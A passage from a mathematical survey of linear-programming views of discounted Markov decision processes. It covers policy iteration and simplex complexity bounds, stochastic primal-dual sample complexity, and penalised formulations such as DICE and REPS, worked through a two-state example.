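The best direction has a closed form. States with no tight action fall at rate 1, and each state with a tight action falls just fast enough to keep that action tight. Suppose the two-state example starts at V = (10, 10), where the slacks are 4 for staying in A, 5 for moving from A, 2 for staying in B and 5 for moving from B. Both values fall at rate 1 and each slack shrinks at rate 1/2, so staying in B becomes tight first, at (6, 6). V(B) must then stay at 6 to keep that action tight, while V(A) continues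 to fall. Moving from A becomes tight at V(A) = 3, before staying in A does, and the method stops at V* = (3, 6) after two steps. From the same start, value iteration goes through (6, 8), (4, 7) and (3.5, 6.5) and never reaches V* exactly.

The difference is larger in Cogill's example, which has two states. Moving to the other state costs 1 from the first state and 2 from the second, while staying costs 3 and 4, so the best policy always moves. Starting from zero and updating one state at a time, the Gauss-Seidel-Jacobi variant approaches the solution at a rate set by the discount. With γ = 0.99, the second state's value is about 55 below its true value of 150 after 100 updates. With the best direction, two steps are enough to reach the solution for any discount.

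The number of steps does not always equal the number of states, because a newly tight action can belong to a state that already has one. The method then replaces the old action with the new one. Cogill proves that these replacements are policy iteration steps on a smaller MDP, in which the aim is to stay among the states with tight actions for as long as possible. There are at most n such subproblems for n states, so the method ends after finitely many steps. Cogill did not find a discount-independent bound on the total number of steps in these subproblems.

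### What counts as fast

An algorithm for linear programs is weakly polynomial if its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the program and the number of digits in its data. It is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the size alone. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, note that a stricter definition also limits the memory used by intermediate numbers.

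Value iteration fails the test even when the discount is fixed. Feinberg and Huang proved this in 2014, and a small change to the two-state example shows the reason. Let staying in A pay 1.5 − ε instead of 1. Staying and moving would be equally good at 1.5, so moving is better by a tiny margin. Start value iteration from zero. After k rounds, the greedy policy moves from A only if

2^k > (1.5 + ε)/(2ε).

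For ε = 0.001 this takes 10 rounds, and for ε = 0.000001 it takes 20. The MDP still has two states and four actions, but the number of rounds grows with the number of digits in one reward. Policy iteration needs at most three switches for any ε, because there are only four deterministic policies. Graur and colleagues describe the same obstacle more generally, observing that no known accuracy that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the discount guarantees that an approximate solution identifies an optimal policy.

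The table gives the main bounds for an MDP with n states and N state-action pairs. The symbol O hides a constant factor, and Õ also hides powers of log N.

| Method | Bound | Strongly polynomial when γ is fixed? | When γ is part of the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | grows with the digits of the rewards | no | no |
| Policy iteration | O(N/(1−γ)·log(1/(1−γ))) rounds | yes | no, exponential in the worst case |
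| Single switches, largest advantage first | O(nN/(1−γ)·log(n/(1−γ))) rounds | yes | yes if transitions are deterministic |
| Ye's interior-point method (2005) | O(N⁴·log(n/(1−γ))) operations | yes | no, the bound grows with the digits of γ |
| Graur and colleagues, randomised | Õ((n²N + n^3.5)·log(1/(1−γ))) operations | yes | no, the bound grows with the digits of γ |

Yinyu Ye proved the bound for single switches with a fixed discount rate in 2011, and showed that it also covers policy iteration. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick removed a factor of n from the bound for policy iteration, and Scherrer then removed n from the logarithm.

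### Why a fixed discount helps

The proof shows that policy iteration permanently eliminates some bad action every few rounds. Let e_k be the largest difference, over all states, between V* and the policy's values after k rounds.

The error after k Newton steps satisfies e_k ≤ γ^k·e₀, because each step raises the values at least as far as one application of T does, and T multiplies the largest difference from V* by at most γ.

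Second, the difference V* − V^π is the total discounted slack, measured at V*, of the actions that π takes. If σ is the largest of these slacks for the first policy, then e₀ ≤ σ/(1−γ). The first policy therefore takes some action whose slack is at least (1−γ)·e₀.

Third, if a later policy still takes this action in that state, its value there is below optimal by at least the action's slack, so e_k ≥ (1−γ)·e₀. This contradicts the first step once γ^k < 1−γ, so no policy uses the action after about log(1/(1−γ))/(1−γ) rounds. Repeating the argument from the current policy removes another action, and at most N − n actions can be removed.

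The size of the rewards cancels because e₀ appears on both sides. In the example, e₀ is 5 and moving from B has slack 4.5, which is more than (1−γ)·e₀ = 2.5. The proof guarantees that policy iteration has dropped this action after two rounds, and in the example it drops it after one.

Cogill quotes Scherrer's bound for single switches with the constants included. With n states and m actions in each, choosing the largest advantage takes at most

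n²(m−1)·(1 + 2/(1−γ)·log(1/(1−γ)))

switches. With 50 states and two actions in each, this is about 9,400 at γ = 1/2 and about 2.3 million at γ = 0.99, compared with more than 10^15 deterministic policies. In practice policy iteration usually needs few rounds, and in workshop slides Ye (2023) calls its record remarkably successful.

The algorithms of Graur and colleagues also work by discarding actions. Given any policy that is not optimal, they identify one of its suboptimal actions using an approximate solution of the MDP and some extra policy evaluations. The deterministic algorithm removes that action and repeats, which takes up to about N rounds. A randomized version picks the policy uniformly at random in each round, so it discards more actions on average and needs only about n rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With 50 states and 100 actions in each, N is 5,000 and n is 50.

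### When the discount is close to 1

A discount factor of γ = 1 − 2^(−50) takes 50 binary digits to write down, but it makes 1/(1−γ) about 10^15. Bounds that contain 1/(1−γ) can therefore be exponential in the length of the input, while bounds that contain only log(1/(1−γ)) grow in proportion to the number of digits.

In 2010, Fearnley constructed MDPs on which policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds. Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers extended this result to discounted MDPs in 2012, using a discount factor γ that changes with the number of states. Since the upper bound holds for every MDP, 1/(1−γ) must grow exponentially in their examples. Melekopoglou and Condon had proved earlier that several rules for choosing single switches can take exponentially many steps. Friedmann, Hansen and Zwick used MDPs to show that randomised rules can take nearly exponential time.

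MDPs with deterministic transitions, like the two-state example, are an exception. Post and Ye prove that repeatedly switching to the single action with the largest advantage reaches an optimal policy in O(n³N²·log² n) switches for any discount shared by all actions, and in O(n⁵N³·log² n) if every action has its own discount. Faster special-purpose algorithms already existed for these MDPs, so the new result is that the general simplex method is also strongly polynomial.

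Their proof relies on frequencies lying at two levels. A deterministic policy leads from each state along a path into a cycle. With one unit of mass starting in every state, an action on a path has a frequency between 1 and n, because each run uses it at most once. An action on a cycle has a frequency between 1/(1−γ) and n/(1−γ). Within each level, frequencies differ by a factor of at most n, whatever the discount. With these starting masses, the best policy in the example moves from A, on a path, with frequency 1, and stays in B, a cycle of length one, with frequency 3. Most switches make small improvements on paths, and the occasional switch that changes a cycle makes a large one. The proof does not carry over to policy iteration. As of 2012, the best upper bound for policy iteration on deterministic MDPs was still exponential, although researchers conjectured that about N rounds were enough.

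### A strongly polynomial algorithm for every linear program

The ellipsoid method solves linear programs in weakly polynomial time. Whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists remained open for decades, and *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* still called it an outstanding open question in October 2026. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November 2026.

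This settles the corresponding question for MDPs, which Cogill listed as open in 2016. The value program has n variables and N constraints, and the discount appears only in its coefficients. One can solve the program for V* with equal objective weights on all states, then choose a greedy action in each state. This takes at most polynomially many arithmetic operations in n and N, however close γ is to 1. The same holds if each action has its own discount below 1, since the constraints are still linear.

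Earlier strongly polynomial algorithms covered linear programs whose constraint matrix is well conditioned in a certain sense. Graur and colleagues point out that for MDPs this conditioning depends on the digits of the transition probabilities, so those algorithms did not directly give a strongly polynomial bound, even with a fixed discount.

The exponential examples for policy iteration still stand, because they concern one method and not the problem itself.

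Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which two players control different states. The value program does not extend directly to these games. V must be at least as large as every action's right-hand side in one player's states and at most as large in the other's, so neither minimising nor maximising V gives the solution.

### The Hirsch conjecture and single switches

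OpenAI released a second result on the same day, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which might seem to count against the simplex method for MDPs. In the early days of linear programming, Hirsch asked whether one can travel between any two corners of a polyhedron along at most f − D edges, where D is its dimension and f is its number of facets (flat faces of the highest dimension). Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the bound by only about 5%. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that some polynomial in f and D always bounds the number of edges needed. OpenAI's disproof, which comes with a machine-checked certificate, constructs polyhedra where the shortest path between some corners is longer than any polynomial allows.

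Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that no simplex method that visits only exact corners can then be polynomial on all linear programs, since even a perfect choice of edges would take too many steps. Huiberts adds that practical implementations perturb the constraints and do not follow this model, and that the smallest polyhedron in the construction has an astronomically large dimension.

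The occupancy program cannot have this problem. When every state has a positive starting probability, its corners are the deterministic policies, and switching the action in one state moves along one edge. Two deterministic policies differ in at most n states, so at most n edges separate any two corners. If every state has at least two actions, this equals Hirsch's original bound of f − D, because the feasible region has f = N facets, one for each constraint d(s,a) ≥ 0, and D = N − n dimensions. In the two-state example, the feasible region is a quadrilateral, and its opposite corners are two edges apart.

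Any deterministic policy can be made optimal in at most n switches, each of which raises the return. Let π be a suboptimal deterministic policy and π* an optimal one. By the performance difference lemma, the advantages under π of the actions of π*, weighted by their frequencies under π*, add up to J(π*) − J(π), which is positive. At least one of those actions therefore has a positive advantage, and switching to it raises the return and makes the two policies agree in one more state. After at most n such switches the policy is optimal. A simplex method has no access to π*, so it cannot tell which of the actions with positive advantage are optimal, and on the exponential examples its rules select switches that lead to much longer paths.

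## Can gradient methods find the saddle point, and how much data do they need?

Policy iteration and the simplex method need exact advantages, which require the transition probabilities. A learner with access only to sampled transitions can instead take gradient steps on the Lagrangian L, descending in V and ascending in d, because each sample gives an unbiased estimate of both gradients. The obvious version of this method fails to converge even when the gradients are exact.

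### Why plain gradient steps spiral outward

Take a game with two numbers, where one player picks x to minimise x·y and the other picks y to maximise it. The saddle point is (0, 0). With step size 0.1, a simultaneous gradient step gives

x′ = x − 0.1·y, y′ = y + 0.1·x,

and therefore x′² + y′² = 1.01·(x² + y²). The distance to the saddle point grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, which is about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Each step is at right angles to the line that leads to the saddle point, so it carries the pair around the solution and slightly outward. A smaller step size η only slows the spiral, because the factor √(1+η²) is always above 1.

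The two-state example contains the same game. Suppose d sums to 1 and uses only the best policy's actions, with weight q on moving from A and 1 − q on staying in B. Then

L = 2.25 + (q − ¼)·(V(B) − V(A) − 3),

which is a product of two numbers, one for each player.

For MDPs in general, an unprojected gradient step changes the squared distance to (V*, d*) by exactly

−2η·Σ d(s,a)·slack(s,a) + η²·(squared length of the gradient),

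with slacks taken at V*. Chen and Wang build their convergence proof on a sampled version of this formula. The first term pulls d away from bad actions. It vanishes once d uses only optimal actions, and from then on only the outward push remains.

### Averaging, extragradient steps and mirror descent

Since the path circles the saddle point, the average of the points along it can be close to the saddle point even if no single point is. In the x·y game, adding up the updates shows that the average of T iterates is at distance |z_T − z₀|/(ηT) from the solution, where z₀ is the first point and z_T the last. Starting at distance 1 with step size 0.01, the iterate is at distance 1.65 after 10,000 steps, but the average is within 0.03. With step size 0.1, the average after 1,000 steps is at distance 1.4, farther away than the start. Averaging therefore needs small steps, bounded sets or both.

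The general proof takes a few lines. Let z = (V, d), and let (V′, d′) be any fixed pair in the allowed sets. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point of that set, and L is linear in each player's variable, so

|z_{t+1} − z′|² ≤ |z_t − z′|² − 2η·[L(V_t, d′) − L(V′, d_t)] + η²G²,

where G bounds the length of the gradient. Summing over T steps and using linearity again gives, for the averages V̄ and d̄,

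L(V̄, d′) − L(V′, d̄) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2,

where D is the largest distance between two points of the allowed sets. With η = D/(G√T) the right-hand side is DG/√T. The left-hand side, maximised over d′ and V′, is the saddle-point gap of the averages. It measures how much the two players could gain by deviating, and it is zero only at a saddle point. (The duality gap between the two linear programs is a different quantity and is always zero here.) Halving the saddle-point gap takes four times as many steps.

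The extragradient method makes the iterates themselves converge. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original point. In the x·y game with step 0.1 this gives

x′ = 0.99·x − 0.1·y, y′ = 0.99·y + 0.1·x.

The squared distance is now multiplied by 0.9901 at each step, so 1,000 steps bring the pair about 145 times closer to the saddle point. Arkadi Nemirovski proved in 2004 that a method of this type, with averaging, reduces the gap in proportion to 1/T when gradients are exact. Noise in sampled gradients slows the rate back to 1/√T, so extragradient steps help less when data are the limiting factor.

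Mirror descent changes how the method measures distance. For d it replaces the squared Euclidean distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions, and the update becomes a multiplication,

d(s,a) ← d(s,a)·exp(η·gradient(s,a)), followed by rescaling so that d sums to 1.

Multiplicative updates for d reduce a factor of √N in its exact-gradient bound to √(log N), where N is the number of state-action pairs. For 5,000 pairs, that is about 3 instead of 71. The iterates can still spiral outward, so these algorithms return averages too. Adding a strictly convex penalty to L stops the rotation, including in problems with cost constraints, but it moves the solution slightly.

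### A stochastic primal-dual method, line by line

The tabular methods below assume a generator, a simulator that returns a reward and a next state for any requested state and action. Chen and Wang's method combines it with plain Euclidean steps. Let R be the largest possible reward, n the number of states and m the number of actions per state. The method gives every state the weight R/√n in the objective, which rescales d to λ = C·d with C = R√n/(1−γ). This puts the errors in V and λ on the same scale, so one step size works for both. Round k goes as follows.

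1. Draw a state s and an action a uniformly at random, and ask the generator for a reward r and a next state s′.
2. Set the step size to β = √(n/k).
3. Add β·[λ(s,a) − R/(m√n)] to V(s), and subtract βγ·λ(s,a) from V(s′). Clip both values to the range from 0 to R/(1−γ).
4. Using the old V, add β·[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] to λ(s,a).
5. Replace λ with the nearest point whose entries are nonnegative, sum to C, and add up to at least R/√n in each state.

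After the last round, the method averages all the λ and normalises the average within each state to get a policy.

Line 3 is a gradient step on V that uses a sampled flow error, and line 4 is a gradient step on λ that uses the temporal difference.

In the two-state example, suppose V starts at (2, 6), d starts at ¼ on every pair, and the first sampled pair is (A, move). The temporal difference is ½·6 − 2 = 1. V becomes (3.5, 4.5). The optimal values are V* = (3, 6), so the first entry overshoots because early steps are large. The weight d(A, move) rises from ¼ to 5/12. The projection then subtracts 1/24 from each of the four weights, leaving ⅜ on (A, move) and 5/24 on each of the others. The policy's probability of moving in A rises from ½ to 9/14.

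Chen and Wang prove that about n⁴m²R²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) rounds give, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of optimal in every state. They also show that if the optimal policy is unique, it can be recovered exactly by taking the action with the largest average weight in each state. Their bound on the number of samples this needs grows with 1/δ², where δ is the smallest slack at V* among suboptimal actions, so it grows without limit as a suboptimal action approaches a tie with the optimal one. In the example, δ is 0.5, the slack of staying in A.

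Uniform sampling draws unpromising actions as often as promising ones, and the projection in line 5 takes about nm operations per round. Chen and Wang say both could be improved.

### Randomised linear programming, line by line

Randomised linear programming, the method of *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem*, addresses both problems. It stores V, a policy π and a distribution ξ over states, and never writes d down. Instead, d is implied by

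d(s,a) = [γ·ξ(s) + (1−γ)/n]·π(a|s).

Every state then has at least its starting mass, (1−γ)/n, without projection. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The method starts with V = 0 and uniform ξ and π, then repeats these lines.

1. Draw s with probability d(s), the bracket above. Draw a from π and s′ from the transition probabilities.
2. Compute Δ = β·[r + γV(s′) − V(s) − 1/(1−γ)] / d(s,a).
3. Add α·[1 − (1−γ)/(n·d(s))] to V(s), subtract αγ from V(s′), and clip both to the range from 0 to 1/(1−γ).
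4. Multiply ξ(s) by 1 + π(a|s)·(e^Δ − 1) and π(a|s) by e^Δ, then rescale both distributions to sum to 1.

At the end it returns the average of the policies. Here β and α are small fixed step sizes.

Line 2 corrects for uneven sampling and also subtracts 1/(1−γ). This shift keeps Δ from being positive, so every sampled action loses weight, and good actions lose the least. The shift is the same for every pair on average, so the rescaling cancels it. Without it, one lucky sample could give a rarely drawn action a very large positive Δ. In the two-state example with rewards divided by 3, V = 0 and d = ¼ everywhere, drawing "stay in B" gives Δ = −4β and drawing "move from B" gives Δ = −8β.

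If binary trees store the probabilities, each round takes time proportional to the logarithms of n and m. Building the trees takes about n²m operations, which is the size of the input. If the data already come in such a format, the method can find a good policy in a large MDP without reading all the transition probabilities.

The 2017 analysis has two parts. The sum of d·slack at V*, for the averaged d, shrinks like √(nm)/((1−γ)√T), up to logarithms. The bound on policy loss from the section on the duality gap then multiplies this sum by n/(1−γ)². Requiring a loss of at most ε gives

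T ≈ n³m/((1−γ)⁶ε²),

and the conversion is responsible for n²/(1−γ)⁴ of it. The analysis improves if all policies visit the states with similar long-run frequencies, between c₁ and c₂ times some fixed distribution. The count is then (c₂/c₁)⁴·nm/((1−γ)⁴ε²). The two-state example does not qualify, since the best policy ends up in B forever and never returns to A.

### From an approximate saddle point to a good policy

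A better conversion removes the factor n² without any condition on the MDP. Let d be any nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and let π be the policy read off d by normalising within each state. For every V,

J(π*) − J(π) = L(V, d*) − L(V^π, d).

Both terms follow from the double robustness of the Lagrangian. The occupancy d* is exact, so L(V, d*) = J(π*) for every V. V^π is exact for π, so L(V^π, d) = J(π), even if d violates the flow constraints.

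If V^π and d* lie in the allowed sets, the right-hand side of the identity is at most the saddle-point gap of (V, d). A pair with gap g therefore gives a policy whose normalised return is within g of the best and whose expected discounted reward is within g/(1−γ) of the best. The box from 0 to R/(1−γ) always contains V^π, so this argument doesn't need the doubled box that Jin and Sidford use to control flow errors.

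For the earlier weights d(A,stay) = ¼ and d(B,stay) = ¾, the sum of d times slack at V* was only half of the true loss of 0.25. Replacing V* with V^π = (2, 6) gives L(V^π, d) = 2.5 − 4/8 = 2, and the identity then gives the exact loss, 2.25 − 2 = 0.25. The condition on V^π matters because the gap could be smaller than the true loss if the V-player could choose only V*.

This identity comes from Cheng and colleagues, who describe it as a change of comparator. Earlier analyses measured an algorithm's output against the fixed pair (V*, d*). The saddle-point gap can be measured against any pair, even one chosen after the algorithm has finished, so the pair can include V^π.

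Sampling makes it harder to justify using V^π in the comparison pair. Gradient noise averages out against a pair fixed in advance, but V^π depends on the same samples that produced the noise. Jin and Sidford handle this by adding a second sequence of iterates, used only in the proof and updated with the noise alone. The regret bound for this sequence limits how much the noise can add to the gap for any comparison pair, and the expected gap rises only by a constant factor.

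### How many samples

Their algorithm draws two samples per round, one to estimate each player's gradient. It updates V with Euclidean steps and d with multiplicative steps. Reaching an expected gap of g takes about nm·H²/g² samples, where H = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. Limiting the loss in discounted reward to ε requires g = ε/H, which takes about nm·H⁴/ε² samples.

The table compares this with the other methods for rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column uses 50 states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. With this γ, values can be as large as 100.

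| Method, with a generator | Samples | Loss at most ε | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Wang | n⁴m²H⁶/ε² | in every state | 2.5·10¹⁹ |
| Randomised linear programming | n³mH⁶/ε² | in every state | 2.5·10¹⁷ |
| The same, with similar visit frequencies | (c₂/c₁)⁴·nmH⁴/ε² | on average over starting states | (c₂/c₁)⁴·10¹⁰ |
| Cheng and colleagues | nmH⁴/ε² | on average over starting states | 10¹⁰ |
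| Jin and Sidford | nmH⁴/ε² | on average over starting states | 10¹⁰ |
| Estimate the transitions, then plan | nmH³/ε² | in every state | 10⁸ |
| Lower bound for any method | nmH³/ε² | in every state | 10⁸ |

Part of the improvement down the table comes from bounding the average loss, which is easier than bounding the loss in every state. Guaranteeing a loss of at most ε in each of n equally weighted states requires an average bound of ε/n, which takes n² times as many samples. In the example, this raises the number of samples from 10¹⁰ to 2.5·10¹³, which is still 10,000 times below randomised linear programming's general bound.

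These are worst-case guarantees, so they are more useful for estimating how the data requirement grows than how much data is needed in practice. For the two-state example with rewards divided by 3, the constants in Jin and Sidford's theorem give about 80 million rounds to guarantee an expected gap of 0.01, although four samples, one per state-action pair, would reveal every transition.

A small MDP shows where the H³ in the lower bound comes from. An action gives reward 1 and keeps the process in its state with probability p. Otherwise all later rewards are 0. The value is 1/(1−γp), which is about H/2 when p = 1 − 1/H. Changing p by 4ε/H² then changes the value by about ε. Each sample is a yes-or-no outcome with variance about 1/H, so detecting that change takes about (1/H)/(4ε/H²)² = H³/(16ε²) samples. This is about 62,500 samples for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, and a hard MDP can require such a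 test at every state-action pair.

The sample bounds for the primal-dual methods are worse by a factor of H because their analysis assumes every temporal difference has the worst-case variance, H². But the discounted variances along a run add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H², so they average at most about H per step over about H steps. Methods that match the lower bound use this fact.

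A 2026 survey by Belomestny and colleagues lists several such methods. Estimating the transition probabilities and then planning matches the lower bound for every ε up to H, if the planner first adds a small perturbation to the rewards. The number of samples needed by ordinary Q-learning, which updates estimates of the best action values from samples, scales as H⁴, as it does for the primal-dual methods. A variance-reduced version, which corrects each update with a more accurate estimate from an earlier phase, reduces this to H³. In 2020, Jin and Sidford listed closing the same gap for primal-dual methods as an open problem.

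Their framework also saves memory, since it stores about nm numbers while a full table of estimated transition probabilities has n²m entries. It extends to problems with limits on cost and to average reward. For average reward, the mixing time t_mix replaces H. It is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state has little effect on where the process is. Jin and Sidford's method then needs about t_mix²·nm/ε² samples. The lower bound in the survey is t_mix·nm/ε², which later methods based on discounted MDPs match.

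### Learning from a single trajectory

Belomestny and colleagues call the generator mainly a theoretical device, since a real learner usually sees one long run of states and cannot choose which state-action pair to sample. None of the primal-dual guarantees in the table covers this case, because their proofs assume fresh, independent draws from chosen distributions.

For a single trajectory under a fixed behaviour policy, the survey gives a rate for Q-learning of about

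H⁴/(μ_min·ε²) + t_mix·H/μ_min

samples, where μ_min is the long-run frequency of the least visited state-action pair. The second term is the cost of consecutive samples being correlated, and it does not depend on ε. Since μ_min is at most 1/(nm), the first term is never better than the generator rate for Q-learning, and it equals that rate when the policy visits all pairs equally often. In the two-state example, choosing actions by coin flip achieves this, with frequency ¼ for each pair.

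In other MDPs, 1/μ_min can be far larger than the number of state-action pairs. Suppose an MDP has 50 states in a row, where one action moves a step to the right and the other returns to the first state. A policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 reaches the last state only after 49 successive moves to the right. Its rarest pairs have frequency 2^(−50), so 1/μ_min is about 10¹⁵, although the MDP has only 100 pairs. The process mixes quickly, since half of all steps return to the start, and a generator could sample every pair directly. Almost all the data is therefore needed for exploration, and no choice of gradient step for V and d can reduce that amount while the behaviour policy stays fixed.

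## What changes when a convex penalty is added to the objective?

The Lagrangian is linear in V and in d, so simultaneous gradient steps circle its saddle point and neither player's best reply is unique there. Subtracting a strictly convex penalty on d gives every V exactly one best reply, which often has a simple formula. Substituting that formula into the Lagrangian removes d and leaves an ordinary minimisation over V. However, the penalty may change the best policy, and a single sampled transition no longer gives an unbiased gradient.

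### Conjugates and Fenchel-Rockafellar duality

The Fenchel conjugate of a function f is

f*(y) = max over x of { x·y − f(x) },

the largest amount by which a line of slope y through the origin exceeds f. The conjugate of ½x² is ½y². A linear function c·x has a conjugate that is 0 at y = c and infinite everywhere else, because for any other slope the difference grows without limit. Conjugates of linear functions therefore act as constraints, while those of functions like ½x² are finite everywhere.

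For convex f and g and a matrix A, Fenchel-Rockafellar duality states that

min over x of { f(x) + g(Ax) } = max over y of { −f*(−Aᵀy) − g*(y) }.

Nachum and Dai derive the dual in three steps. First, they write g(Ax) as the maximum over y of y·Ax − g*(y), because a convex function is the conjugate of its own conjugate (given a mild continuity condition). Second, they exchange the minimum over x with the maximum over y, the only step that needs a further condition, such as Slater's. Third, they replace the remaining minimum over x of f(x) + (Aᵀy)·x with −f*(−Aᵀy), which is equal to it by definition.

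Linear programming duality is a special case. Let f(x) be c·x for x ≥ 0 and infinite otherwise, and let g be 0 at b and infinite elsewhere. The left-hand side then minimises c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. The conjugate f*(u) is 0 if u ≤ c and infinite otherwise, and g*(y) = b·y. After a change of sign in y, the right-hand side maximises b·y subject to Aᵀy ≤ c, which is the usual dual.

### From a game to a minimisation over V

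Let q(s,a) be a reference distribution over state-action pairs, for example their frequencies in a dataset. An f-divergence measures how far d is from q:

D_f(d‖q) = Σ q(s,a)·f(d(s,a)/q(s,a)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The penalised occupancy program is to

maximise Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a) − α·D_f(d‖q)

subject to the flow constraints and d ≥ 0, with α > 0 setting the strength of the penalty. Write w = d/q for the ratio of the two frequencies, and e(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)] − V(s) for minus the slack. The Lagrangian becomes

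(1−γ)·μ0·V + Σ q(s,a)·[w(s,a)·e(s,a) − α·f(w(s,a))].

Each w(s,a) now appears in a term of its own, so we can maximise the terms separately. Setting the derivative e − α·f′(w) to zero, and replacing negative answers with zero, gives

w(s,a) = max{0, (f′)⁻¹(e(s,a)/α)}.

Substituting this back leaves

minimise over V: (1−γ)·μ0·V + α·Σ q(s,a)·f₊*(e(s,a)/α),

where f₊* is the conjugate of f with x restricted to x ≥ 0. V has no constraints, because violating a Bellman inequality now costs a finite amount. OptiDICE, a method for learning from fixed datasets, uses this objective, as Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain.

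With f(x) = ½(x−1)², the ratio is w = max{0, 1 + e/α}. In the two-state example with α = ½ and q = ¼ on every state-action pair (the occupancy of a policy that flips a coin in each state), the minimiser is V = (7/3, 13/3). In state A, e is −1/6 for both staying and moving, so w is 2/3 for both. In state B, e is 5/6 for staying and −19/6 for moving, so w is 8/3 and 0. Multiplying w by q gives d = (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0), which satisfies both flow constraints. The penalised return of d is 13/6 − 1/4 = 23/12, which equals the objective at V, so the duality gap is still zero.

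This V is below V* = (3, 6) in both states and violates the Bellman inequality for staying in B, but it is a value function for the modified rewards r − α·f′(w). Under these rewards, staying in B once gives 3 − ½·(5/3) = 13/6, and staying there forever has value 13/3. The penalty lowers the reward of state-action pairs that are more frequent under the policy than in the data, and raises the reward of pairs that are less frequent.

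As with L, the derivative of the new objective with respect to V(s) is the flow error at s, but the error is now computed for the d recovered from V. At the minimum all flow errors are zero, so normalising d within each state gives the best policy for the penalised program.

### The KL penalty and soft maxima

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the f-divergence with f(x) = x·log x. If d ranges over distributions that sum to 1, the best reply to V is

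d(s,a) = q(s,a)·exp(e(s,a)/α) / Σ q(s′,a′)·exp(e(s′,a′)/α),

and substituting it gives the objective

(1−γ)·μ0·V + α·log Σ q(s,a)·exp(e(s,a)/α).

The second term is a log-mean-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. Without a penalty, the corresponding term was the largest violation, which is 1 at V = (2, 6). At the same V, the log-mean-exp is 0.17 for α = 1 and 0.86 for α = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as α shrinks.

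Relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Peters, Mülling and Altun introduced in 2010, minimises this objective. The policy it recovers is

π(a|s) ∝ q(a|s)·exp([r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)]]/α),

the reference policy tilted towards better actions. V(s) cancels because it is the same for every action. With a large action space, one can fit the policy by weighted imitation of the recorded actions, as before, with weights exp(e/α).

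A different entropy penalty leads to the soft Bellman equation. Ying and Zhu penalise the sum of d(s,a)·log π(a|s), where π is the policy read off d. Only the randomness of the choice within each state matters here, not the frequency of the state. Writing d(s,a) = d(s)·π(a|s), the mass d(s) multiplies everything in the bracket

Σ_a π(a|s)·[e(s,a) − α·log π(a|s)],

whose maximum over π is α·log Σ_a exp(e(s,a)/α). If this maximum is positive in any state, raising d(s) increases the Lagrangian without limit, so it must be at most zero. The result is still a constrained program for V, but with one nonlinear constraint per state, which holds with equality at the optimum:

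V(s) = α·log Σ_a exp([r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)]]/α).

This is the Bellman optimality equation with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. The right-hand side is still a contraction, so the solution is unique. For α = ½, the two-state example has V ≈ (3.18, 6.00) and a policy that moves from A with probability 0.69. V(A) exceeds 3 because it includes the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the policy's return is about 2.20.

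Ying and Zhu cite a unified account of entropy-regularised MDPs by Neu, Jonsson and Gómez (2017) for the property that lets d(s) factor out. The KL divergence between whole occupancies lacks this property, so REPS has no constraints on V, whereas the conditional entropy keeps one constraint per state.

### Evaluating a fixed policy: the answer stays the same

The dual of the program for evaluating a fixed policy π has only one feasible point, d^π, so replacing the reward with any penalty leaves the solution unchanged. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) uses this to estimate the ratios w = d^π/q from recorded transitions. DICE stands for distribution correction estimation.

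Their starting point is that ½·m·x² − n·x is smallest at x = n/m. Applied to every state-action pair, this means that the function x minimising

½·E_q[x(s,a)²] − E_{d^π}[x(s,a)]

is d^π/q. The second average needs samples from π, which are not available. They therefore write x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ·E[ν(s′,a′)], where s′ is the next state and π picks a′. The discounted sum telescopes, and the second average becomes (1−γ)·E[ν(s₀,a₀)], which needs only starting states. At the minimum over ν, the residual ν(s,a) − γ·E[ν(s′,a′)] equals the ratio.

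For the policy "move from A, stay in B" and the coin-flip data, ν is 2, 4, 6 and 2 in the usual order. The residuals are 0, 1, 3 and 0, so the return is ¼·(1·0 + 3·3) = 2.25. The method can be used without knowing which policy produced the data.

Importance sampling, the older way to correct for the mismatch, multiplies the probability ratios of all actions along a trajectory. When the data come from coin-flip actions and the target policy is deterministic, a 50-step trajectory has weight 2^50 if every action matches the target policy and 0 otherwise. The visitation ratios in the example never exceed 3.

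Nachum and colleagues bound the mean squared error by the sum of three terms, which account for the limits of the function families, imperfect optimisation, and having only N sampled transitions. The last term shrinks like 1/√N. On Taxi, a small task where they could solve the equations exactly, DualDICE and an earlier method based on temporal differences performed similarly. With neural networks on two control tasks, DualDICE gave accurate estimates, while the earlier method was unreliable on one task and learned nothing on the other. The choice of f does not affect the exact solution, but it did affect the optimisation. Among five powers of |x|, the exponent 3/2 gave the smallest errors on a simple navigation task.

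### Optimising the policy: how far the answer moves

The occupancy program has many feasible points, so a penalty can change its solution. The table shows the penalised optimum in the two-state example, with coin-flip data as the reference.

| α | Quadratic penalty: probability of moving from A | Return | KL penalty: probability of moving from A | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.41 | 1.58 | 0.44 | 1.60 |
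| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.17 | 0.59 | 2.18 |
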